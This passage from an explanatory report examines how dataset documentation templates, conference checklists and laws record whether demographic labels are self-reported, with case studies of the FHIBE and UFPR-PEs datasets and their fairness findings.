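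| Template | Relevant wording or options | Does it reveal whether a demographic label is self-reported? |
|---|---|---|
| *Datasheets for Datasets* | Whether data was "directly observable", "reported by subjects" or "indirectly inferred/derived from other data" | Yes, if the creator answers separately for each column |
| *Healthsheet* | The same question with medical examples | Yes, on the same condition |
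| *CrowdWorkSheets* | "who is annotating the data, and why is that important?" | No, because it deals with crowdworkers' labels |
| STANDING Together | "how and why individuals' attributes are provided" | Yes, if the creator follows the explanatory notes |
| DataRubrics | One of six types of annotator | No |

*Datasheets for Datasets* comes close to asking for the labelling source. One of its questions includes a model's guess at someone's age as an example of inferred data. Another covers who helped collect the data, such as students or crowdworkers, and what they were paid.

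However, none of the three options clearly covers a stranger's judgement. An annotator who decides that a face is a woman's has no report from her, and may not think of the decision as an inference. A dataset creator who thinks gender is visible could reasonably choose "directly observable". The question also refers to "the data associated with each instance" as though all of it had one source, so someone documenting VGGFace2 could answer "Google Image Search" without mentioning the gender column.

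*Healthsheet* (2022) adapts the same form for medical data and includes a completed example. Its answer on how the data was acquired is that clinical staff collected it or it came from the hospital's record system. That is probably enough detail for a heart rate, but it leaves open whether a patient was asked their race or a clerk guessed it. On the question of who was involved, the people completing the example wrote that they "could only find high-level information regarding the groups involved".

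Two other templates cover annotators in more detail. *Data Statements for NLP*, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, emphasises annotators' roles and backgrounds. *CrowdWorkSheets* has questions for each stage of a crowdsourcing project, from writing the task and choosing annotators to releasing the data. Its creators argue that relevant experience doesn't always match demographic categories. They cite a study of tweets by young people involved with gangs in Chicago, in which local people with community ties labelled the tweets very differently from trained graduate students in social work. A form that recorded only age, gender and race could leave out those ties.

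### Recommendations for health datasets

The STANDING Together recommendations state the clearest preference for self-reports. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them, according to *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024). The team used a Delphi process, in which participants vote on draft items over several rounds and the organisers revise the items in response. The first online round had 194 participants, and 26 people took part in a final meeting. The process produced 18 recommendations for dataset creators and 11 for dataset users.

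One recommendation covers individuals' attributes, such as race and gender. According to the notes, people should report these themselves "wherever possible". If a health worker or researcher reported them, or a computer generated them, the dataset's creator should explain how and why. The creator should also give the share of people recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and explain these entries if possible. A dataset like Common Voice, which moved people from "other" to "No Information", would have to describe that change.

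The preference for self-reports appears only in the notes. The recommendation itself uses the more general wording in the table, so a creator who read only the recommendation might write just "from hospital records".

For labels in general, including diagnoses, the creator should describe "who decided what labels to include" and "how they were generated". The person who decides on a category is often not the person who applies it. For example, a hospital committee might choose "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" as the options, and a group of trainees might then label the X-rays. A description of how the labels were generated should mention the trainees, but a creator could also just write "by reading the X-rays". The recommendation does ask creators to point out labels that depended on individuals' discretion, which would include these.

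The recommendations also cover inherited data better than the adapted datasheet for machine translation does. Creators who build on an older dataset can refer to its documentation if that is still accurate, and should say when information is unavailable. Developers who use a dataset with incomplete documentation should also state and explain this. Readers would then at least know when a source is unknown. The recommendations are not binding, but a funder or regulator could make them so.

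### A field for "unknown origin"

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) argues that open-ended questions allow vague answers. It proposes DataRubrics, a set of fixed categories. A reviewer or a language model chooses the categories that fit a paper, giving a reason and citing the relevant passage for each choice. One category is "Unknown Origin".

Reviewers mark the source of the raw data as unknown when a paper doesn't report where its text or images came from, or when they came from the web with unclear provenance. A separate field records who labelled the data. Its six options are one human expert, several human experts, one human non-expert, several human non-experts, an AI model, and an automatic process such as a rule. There is no "not stated" option, so if a paper has labels but doesn't say who made them, the reviewer must choose an option without evidence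 or leave the entry out.

Under the DataRubrics instructions for quality checks, people count as non-experts if the paper gives no information about them. This rule is cautious about quality, but it would record people whose expertise is unknown as non-experts, so anyone who later counted the entries could not separate them from the known non-experts.

The categories also don't distinguish self-reports from labels given by others. "Expert" includes both specialists and members of the group a task concerns, so a speaker who reports her own gender and a woman who guesses other speakers' genders could both count as experts. Adding "the person described" and "not stated" to the list would make it more useful for fairness evaluations.

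Specialists had difficulty even with the existing options. Winata and colleagues had them apply DataRubrics to 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with a second specialist checking each one. When the team re-examined 100 of the resulting entries with the help of a language model, 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors were human-written annotations recorded as model-generated. If specialists can't reliably tell whether a person or a model did the work, the papers are probably often unclear about it.

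When labels come from a model, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model and version, the prompts, the decision rules and how the researchers checked the output. Later users could then measure the model's errors themselves, if the model is still available.

### How many datasets have a completed template

Heinke and colleagues compared five templates and searched for completed examples of each. These were Datasheets, Healthsheets, Data Cards, the Dataset Nutrition Label, and a set of documents based on software development practices, which they call Accountability Documentation. They broke each template into the separate pieces of information it requests, then did the same with the STANDING Together recommendations.

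The templates covered 138 different pieces of information, and 76 appeared in only one template. For example, only the Data Card included certain details about annotation. Only the Dataset Nutrition Label recorded who had completed the documentation and how well they knew the dataset. This is useful for inherited data because readers can see when the answers come from someone who was not there when the dataset was made.

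None of the five templates covered all 51 pieces of information in the STANDING Together recommendations. The Healthsheet covered the most, with 29, and the Data Card the fewest, with 16. Thirteen of the 51 were missing from all five templates, including a description of bias that the labelling process might have introduced. The templates include questions about how data was acquired and who was involved, but none about whether those people might have labelled some groups less accurately than others, which a fairness evaluator needs to know.

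The search for completed examples found 260 documents describing 254 datasets. Most were Datasheets (176) or Data Cards (55). Only 18 described health datasets, and the search found only two Healthsheets and no Accountability Documentation.

Heinke and colleagues also analysed 1,332 papers that cite *Datasheets for Datasets* and found that 64, or 4.8%, contained or mentioned a completed datasheet. This is weak evidence about how many dataset creators use the form, because many papers cite it in a discussion of ethics and have no dataset of their own to document. The researchers also read only the 246 papers in which a keyword such as "datasheet" appeared at least twice.

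The total of 260 is probably a large undercount too. The citation search covered only journal articles, while machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. The NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks section has encouraged authors to use these templates since 2021. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues examined 232 dataset papers from the section's first three years and found that 91% had documentation attached. That is about 211 documents from one section of one conference, though some may not follow any of the five templates. The search's restriction to journals explains less well why almost no completed templates were found for health datasets, since medical researchers usually publish in journals.

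Conferences also differ in whether they ask for such documentation. Winata and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the main computer vision conferences neither required nor promoted it. Those conferences are an important outlet for image research, and many of the datasets with unexplained gender and race labels consist of images. Interspeech, a speech conference, introduced a checklist in 2024 that covers languages, hours of audio and the distribution of labels. Under this checklist, a dataset's creator could report that 60% of speakers are labelled "female" without explaining who assigned the labels.

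### Whether templates change what people report

The NeurIPS papers give some idea of what happens when authors do attach documentation. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues compared them with the papers from the two scientific journals:

| Item reported | Journal papers | NeurIPS dataset papers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalises | 8.1% | 65.1% |
| Social concerns, such as bias or privacy | 12.4% | 58.4% |
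| Plans for maintaining the data | 0.4% | 53.9% |
| Profile of the annotators | 3.6% | 2.2% |

Authors at NeurIPS were far more likely to report the first three items, but no more likely to describe their annotators, so documentation can be attached and still leave the annotators out. The comparison doesn't prove that templates caused the differences, since people who build datasets for machine learning may have other reasons to discuss the data's limits.

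This may be partly because the templates accept a brief answer. A creator who writes "crowdworkers" has answered the question in *Datasheets for Datasets* without giving a profile. The share of papers that name the type of source is therefore likely to be much higher than 2.2%. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues propose a more specific form that records the number of people, their demographics and qualifications, and whether they were colleagues, contractors, crowdworkers or volunteers. Creators would complete it separately for each stage of the work, so that they could not describe the people who collected the pictures in place of those who labelled them.

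The placement of a question on a form may also matter. About 12% of papers in *Scientific Data* mentioned limits on the data, compared with under 1% in *Data in Brief*. *Scientific Data* asks authors to include a "Usage Notes" section, and 61% of its papers that mentioned limits had relevant passages there. A required heading called "Who assigned the labels" might have a similar effect, though nobody appears to have tested one.

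### The test of the ACL checklist

The Association for Computational Linguistics introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist in 2022 to get authors to consider data, annotation and ethics when they submit a paper. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether descriptions of human annotation improved afterwards. They used the Reportage Score, which is the share of relevant items that authors report for each annotation task.

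Comparing the average score before and after 2022 would be misleading, because scores were already rising. The team therefore used an interrupted time series. This method fits a trend to the years before a change, extends it into the following years, and compares the extended line with what happened. A standard version of the model is

score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *D* × (*t* − 4)

where *t* is the number of years since 2018, and *D* is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 onwards. The yearly rise before the checklist is *b*. The value of *c* measures any sudden jump in 2022, and *d* measures how much the yearly rise changed after that.

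Suppose the average score was 0.40 in 2018 and rose by 0.02 a year to 0.46 in 2021. The extended line would reach 0.48 in 2022 and 0.54 in 2025. If the actual scores were 0.49 in 2022 and 0.52 in 2025, with steady growth in between, *c* would be 0.01 and *d* would be −0.01. Scores would have been slightly above the old trend in 2022 and then risen half as fast. By 2025 they would be below the extended line but higher than in any earlier year.

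Scores shifted up modestly in 2022, but there was no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and they then rose more slowly than before. Taken at face value, this might suggest that the checklist achieved little or even slowed progress.

That conclusion is doubtful because the extended line rests on only four years of data, and nobody knows whether scores would have kept rising at the same rate without a checklist. Early gains may have been easier to make than later ones. The study also has no comparison group of similar conferences that never introduced a checklist, so it can't separate the checklist's effect from other changes in the field after 2022.

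Authors may also have started to respond before the ACL checklist's official date. The checklist was based on one that NeurIPS introduced in 2021, and reporting rose sharply around that year for some kinds of annotation. If authors had begun to follow the new standards in 2021, their improvement would count as part of the trend before the ACL checklist. The line extended from that trend would then be too steep, which would make the checklist's measured effect too small.

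Kunilovskaya and colleagues also examined whether the slowdown came from the growing share of tasks that rate model output, which authors describe less fully. That growth would lower the average score even if every kind of task improved. But scores levelled off at about the same time for these tasks and for those that created datasets, so the changing mix can't explain the whole slowdown.

The test provides little evidence about the labelling source in particular. The score combines many items, and averaging can hide a gain in any one of them. Most papers in this sample already gave at least a broad description of their annotators before 2022, which left little room for improvement on that item. A more informative test would track one checklist question, such as whether authors describe the annotators' backgrounds, and compare conferences that introduced it in different years.

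### Legal duties

Laws can require documentation where templates only encourage it, but the two best-known examples are more specific about labels than about who assigned them.

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 10 requires developers to manage their training and test data properly, with attention to its origin and to preparation steps such as annotation and labelling. They must also examine the data for possible biases. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include, where relevant, the datasets' origin and the "labelling procedures".

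A description of the labelling procedure would normally reveal whether people or software did the work, but neither provision explicitly requires the developer to identify the type of annotator or to state whether people reported their own race or gender. A developer could write that "annotators followed written guidelines and a supervisor checked a sample" without indicating who the annotators were. The duty to describe the data's origin may not help either, since a developer could apply it only to the photographs or text. Developers must keep the technical documentation for the authorities, but the Act doesn't require them to publish it, so outside researchers may never see it.

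The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers should check the latest amendments before relying on the original date.

California's AB 2013 covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers who offer such systems to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets and, for labelled data, the types of labels, but it does not have to include who assigned them. A developer with a collection of labelled faces could meet the label requirement by stating that the labels cover age and gender,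 regardless of whether they came from the people pictured, crowdworkers or another model.

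## Datasets that record who gave each label, and what that costs

Some dataset creators record where every label came from even though no law requires it. The most detailed example is probably the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI built to test whether image software works equally well for different people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people pictured agreed to take part, were paid, and reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry.

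### One photograph, from upload to release

Suppose a woman in Kenya hears about the project from a data vendor, a company Sony paid to find participants. She passes a short English test, signs consent and copyright forms, and uploads a photograph of herself. She gives her ancestry once. For each picture, she reports her age and pronouns, describes her hair, skin tone and pose, and notes the weather and the type of place. If her brother is in the picture with her, he has to sign his own consent form and report his own details.

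An annotator then traces the outlines of her face, body and clothes and marks points such as her elbows. A checker at the vendor can correct this work. A checker who disagrees with the woman about something visible, such as her hair colour, can add a second value, and FHIBE includes both. Checkers can't change her pronouns, age or ancestry.

Sony's own checkers review the picture again, remove details such as number plates, and paint over any passers-by. The released file contains her labels and an anonymous number for each person who made or checked an annotation. Users can also look up the age, pronouns and ancestry of those who described themselves. A table in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) shows whether each type of label came from the camera, the person pictured or an annotator.

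The documentation still contains inconsistencies. In one passage, Hutiri and Hoag list gender identity and biological sex among the attributes people reported, but Xiang and colleagues say they chose pronouns instead because gender identity and sex are more sensitive. The datasheet gives totals of 296 annotators and 184 checkers, while the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* gives 333 and 79. According to the supplement, 50 annotators and 50 checkers did not describe themselves. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* that crowdworkers had to provide this information but vendors' employees did not.

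### How reliable the self-reports are

Hutiri and Hoag take pronouns and age "at face value" because nobody can verify them. Checkers could not change the labels for pronouns, age and ancestry. The supplement reports near-perfect consistency for these labels when different vendors processed the same 70 pictures, which shows only that the vendors passed them on intact.

Sony could check the skin tone labels because skin tone is visible. Three specialists relabelled 500 of the pictures and chose the same one of six skin tones as the collected label only about half the time. The agreement scores for two vendors were 0.53 and 0.48, below Sony's threshold of 0.75 for acceptable agreement. Many of the mismatches may be between neighbouring tones, but for skin tone, the participant's answer is not obviously better than an observer's.

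Fraud is a more serious problem. Vendors offered more money for participants who were hard to find, such as older people, so someone could profit by submitting a stranger's pictures. The "self-reported" labels on those pictures would then come from a third party with a reason to lie. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images, supposedly of 1,718 participants. They then searched the web for a random 400 of the 2,017 people who remained and found 14 of them, or 3.5%. At that rate, about 57 of the other 1,617 would also be doubtful. The true number could be lower, because some participants may have posted their own pictures online, or higher, because image searches miss a lot.

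### Disparities, and which of them needed self-reports

Xiang and colleagues compare FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets used in fairness evaluations. Most came from the web, directly or through another dataset, and their creators have since withdrawn seven. Only four mention consent. Datasets with detailed outlines of people, such as COCO, have few demographic labels, none of them self-reported. Sony's team chose the points of comparison, so FHIBE's good results on them are unsurprising, but the lack of self-reports fits what other audits have found.

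The team then tested existing systems on FHIBE. For face verification (deciding whether two pictures show the same person), they set each system to wrongly accept 0.1% of pairs showing different people. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that each system accepted.

| System | People who use "she" | People who use "he" |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 60% | 82% |
| ArcFace | 87% | 98% |
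| CurricularFace | 97% | 99% |

On IMDB-WIKI, whose gender labels come from online profiles, the same systems showed gaps of at most 4 points. The two datasets also contain different pictures, so we can't attribute the difference in gaps to self-reporting. Xiang and colleagues trace the gap in FHIBE to hairstyles, which varied more among people who use the pronoun "she".

Annotators' labels would probably have revealed this gap too, since most people who use "she" presumably look like women to an annotator. Several other findings needed no self-reports. One face detector did worse on people who use "he" partly because it missed bald men. Software that divides a face into parts did worse on older people, largely because of grey and white facial hair. A person detector seemed to do better on people with darker skin in FHIBE, while an earlier dataset, FACET, suggested the opposite. The difference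 in FHIBE disappeared among pictures that showed most of the body. Anyone can see baldness, facial hair and how much of the body is showing in a photograph, so these explanations depended more on detailed annotation than on who supplied the demographic labels.

Self-reports matter most in tests of misgendering. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, often got the gender wrong for people whose hair did not fit gender stereotypes, such as long-haired people who use "he". Annotators' labels could hide such errors, as with the phone line that misgenders callers. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, got pronouns wrong about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". When asked what crimes a person had committed, it also gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry. Annotators could have identified ancestry only roughly.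 Both models are several years old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

Xiang and colleagues did not have annotators guess the same people's pronouns, ages and ancestry, so their results can't show how much the labelling source changes each disparity.

FHIBE also shows that collecting a label doesn't guarantee that evaluators will use it. Participants could choose "they", "ze" or "none of the above", but the supplement's results by pronoun cover only "she" and "he". The skin-tone groups in those results add up to 10,941 appearances of a person and the two pronoun groups to 10,862, so at least 79 appearances belong to people who chose neither pronoun.

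### Money and small groups

Sony paid vendors about $308,500 for 28,703 images and rejected most of them, often because of poor quality or problems with consent forms. Checking, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total comes to roughly $74 per published image, or $383 per person. These figures exclude the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project, at least part-time, over two to three years. GeoDE, a dataset of object photographs, cost $1.08 per image, also excluding researchers' time.

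Sony must have spent very little on recording the source of each label, because adding "self-reported" or an annotator's number to an existing label costs almost nothing. The expensive part was finding people, paying them and checking their forms. The typical participant earned 12 times the local minimum wage for the time the task took.

Even at this price, many groups are tiny. Combining age, pronoun, detailed ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of 9 images each. In a group of nine images, each failure adds 11 percentage points to the error rate. Nine images may also show only one or two people, since the main participants average six pictures each. Xiang and colleagues sensibly compared only groups with at least ten people, which must exclude most of the 1,234.

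They found the largest disparities in such combined groups. For one face detector, the median score was 38% lower for people over 60 who use "he" and have fairly dark skin than for those aged 18 to 29 with the lightest skin. The team picked the best-scoring and worst-scoring of many groups, which tends to exaggerate a gap even when each comparison is statistically significant.

### Who took part

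Sony wanted roughly equal numbers across 50 broad groups but didn't get them. People aged 18 to 29 account for over half of all appearances. The regional balance is also uneven, as it is in Casual Conversations V2, the video dataset that supplied most of the queer speakers in the speech audit:

| Region | FHIBE (images) | Casual Conversations V2 (videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 0% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 49.8% |
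| Europe | 4.4% | 0% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| North America | 6.0% | 7.7% |

Participants in FHIBE had to read English. Sony also excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Removing suspicious pictures made the dataset less balanced, because those pictures more often showed older people, people with lighter skin, and people with ancestry in Europe, the Americas or Oceania.

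Everyone in FHIBE was also willing to publish their face next to their pronouns and ancestry. Fear of disclosure may therefore have kept some groups small, as in Common Voice. The pictures people chose to submit were relatively easy for software, with one or two people near the centre of the frame. Systems did better on FHIBE than on web pictures in many tasks, so error rates on FHIBE probably understate how often these systems fail elsewhere.

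Casual Conversations V2 has nearly three times as many people as FHIBE, from seven countries, in 26,467 videos. The participants reported their own age, gender, language, location and disability status, while annotators labelled skin tone and the sound of the voice. Researchers can therefore use it to test speech systems and to compare disabled people with others. Sony collected disability information for FHIBE but published only totals, which protects participants but prevents that comparison. However, the people in Casual Conversations V2 mostly face the camera indoors with only their head and shoulders visible, and the dataset has no body outlines, so it is a poor test for software that has to find a whole person in a street.

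### Self-declared race from an official record

A public record can supply self-reports without the cost of recruiting anyone, if it is clear who filled it in. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) used the race or colour that elected Brazilian politicians had declared to the country's electoral court. Its 547,519 face images of 5,103 politicians came from 10,811 short video clips, and a face recogniser had to match each face to one of 70,861 official portraits. The labels follow the Brazilian census, including *parda*, a category that covers 45.3% of Brazilians and has no direct equivalent in US or European lists.

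The recogniser put the right person first for 95.4% of images. When Diano and colleagues divided the images by difficulty, accuracy was 99.97% for easy ones, 98.97% for medium ones and 19.1% for hard ones. Accuracy differed very little between racial groups on easy and medium images. On hard images, the recogniser did best for white politicians, followed by black and *parda* politicians at similar levels, and worst for yellow (the census term for people of East Asian descent) and indigenous politicians. Diano and colleagues plot these gaps but don't give them as percentages.

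In a second test, where some faces had no matching portrait, accuracy was highest for indigenous politicians and lowest for yellow politicians. This reversal could come from the different task or from small numbers. If indigenous people made up the same share of the dataset as of Brazil's population (0.6%), it would include only about 31 of them.

The difficulty levels also make the gaps hard to interpret. An image counts as hard if its similarity score with the person's own portrait is 0.30 or less, and the scores apparently came from the recogniser under test. If so, low accuracy on hard images is almost guaranteed. Comparing groups within each level can also hide a disparity. Suppose 4% of white politicians' images and 8% of indigenous politicians' images are hard, and the recogniser is right for 19% of hard images and 99.5% of the rest in both groups. There is no gap within either level,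 but overall accuracy is 96.3% for white politicians and 93.1% for indigenous ones. The share of each group's images that are hard would therefore be an important result as well.

Diano and colleagues acknowledge four other limits. Politicians' declarations may reflect electoral quotas and public funding rules as well as identity. The amount and quality of video varies between regions and groups. The dataset excludes faces that the detection software missed, and the researchers expect this to make the gaps look smaller than they are. They also tested only one recogniser. The first limit matters most here, because a politician who would benefit from a category can declare it, and the label will still be a genuine self-report.

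### Surveillance, re-identification and imposed categories

Collecting self-reported demographics creates risks for the people who provide them. Better test data can help developers make face recognition more accurate for a minority, which also makes that minority easier to track. Xiang and colleagues mention concerns about making marginalised groups too visible, and suggest that finding the cause of an error, such as varied hairstyles, may reduce the need for more pictures of those groups. FHIBE's rules forbid using it to train most AI systems or to test tools for law enforcement, but they can't stop a company from testing a general face recogniser on FHIBE, improving it and later selling it to the police.

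Someone could also identify the people pictured, or use their faces for fake videos. Hutiri and Hoag admit they can't guarantee anonymity. Sony withholds names, exact locations and countries of residence, and users must agree not to identify anyone. Hutiri and Hoag compare the remaining risk to that of posting pictures on social media. The comparison seems too reassuring, because a social media post doesn't usually include a person's ancestry and skin tone in a form a program can search. The access controls were also light at first, because anyone who registered and accepted the terms could download FHIBE immediately. UFPR-PEs is available only on request and for academic work.

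Participants in FHIBE can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony promises to process requests within 30 days, replace the pictures with similar ones where possible, and tell users to delete the old version. Participants have more protection than people in scraped datasets, but withdrawing can't undo software or research that already relied on their pictures. By October 2026, Sony had moved FHIBE to the Mozilla Data Collective platform. In its *Website Terms of Use* (2026), Sony ended the licences of everyone who had downloaded the dataset earlier and told them to delete their copies, but it is impossible to check whether they all did.

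Withdrawal also makes evaluation results harder to compare. According to Sony AI's *fhibe evaluation api*, the code released for running the tests, Sony planned to remove people who withdrew from the dataset every month. Two teams could then get different results for the same system using different versions of the dataset, and neither is allowed to keep the old version to find out why. In a group with nine images, removing one person could change the error rate a great deal.

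A third objection is that any list of categories makes people describe themselves in someone else's terms. Sony asked for ancestry instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and some countries restrict collecting them. This makes worldwide comparisons easier, but evaluators studying racial discrimination in the United States can't recover race from the answers. A Black American, for example, could reasonably choose Africa, the Americas or both. Xiang and colleagues also let participants write their own answers, which they publish only as "Not Listed" to protect privacy. The supplement shows this option for nationality, hair and pose, but not for pronouns or ancestry, where people are most likely to object to the list.

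### When nobody can ask

Teams working with scraped photographs can still say where their labels came from, as Garcia and colleagues did. They can also put part of that information in the label's name. FACET's creators call their labels "perceived gender", and a set of labels for Google's Open Images uses "gender presentation". If a model assigned the label, a team can call it "inferred gender".

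Calling a gender label "perceived" is accurate only if someone judged the person's appearance. For VGGFace2 the word would be a guess, because the gender labels may have come from DBpedia. Anyone who shares a copy of the dataset could instead name the column "gender, source not documented", so that users would know to find out more before comparing error rates for women and men.
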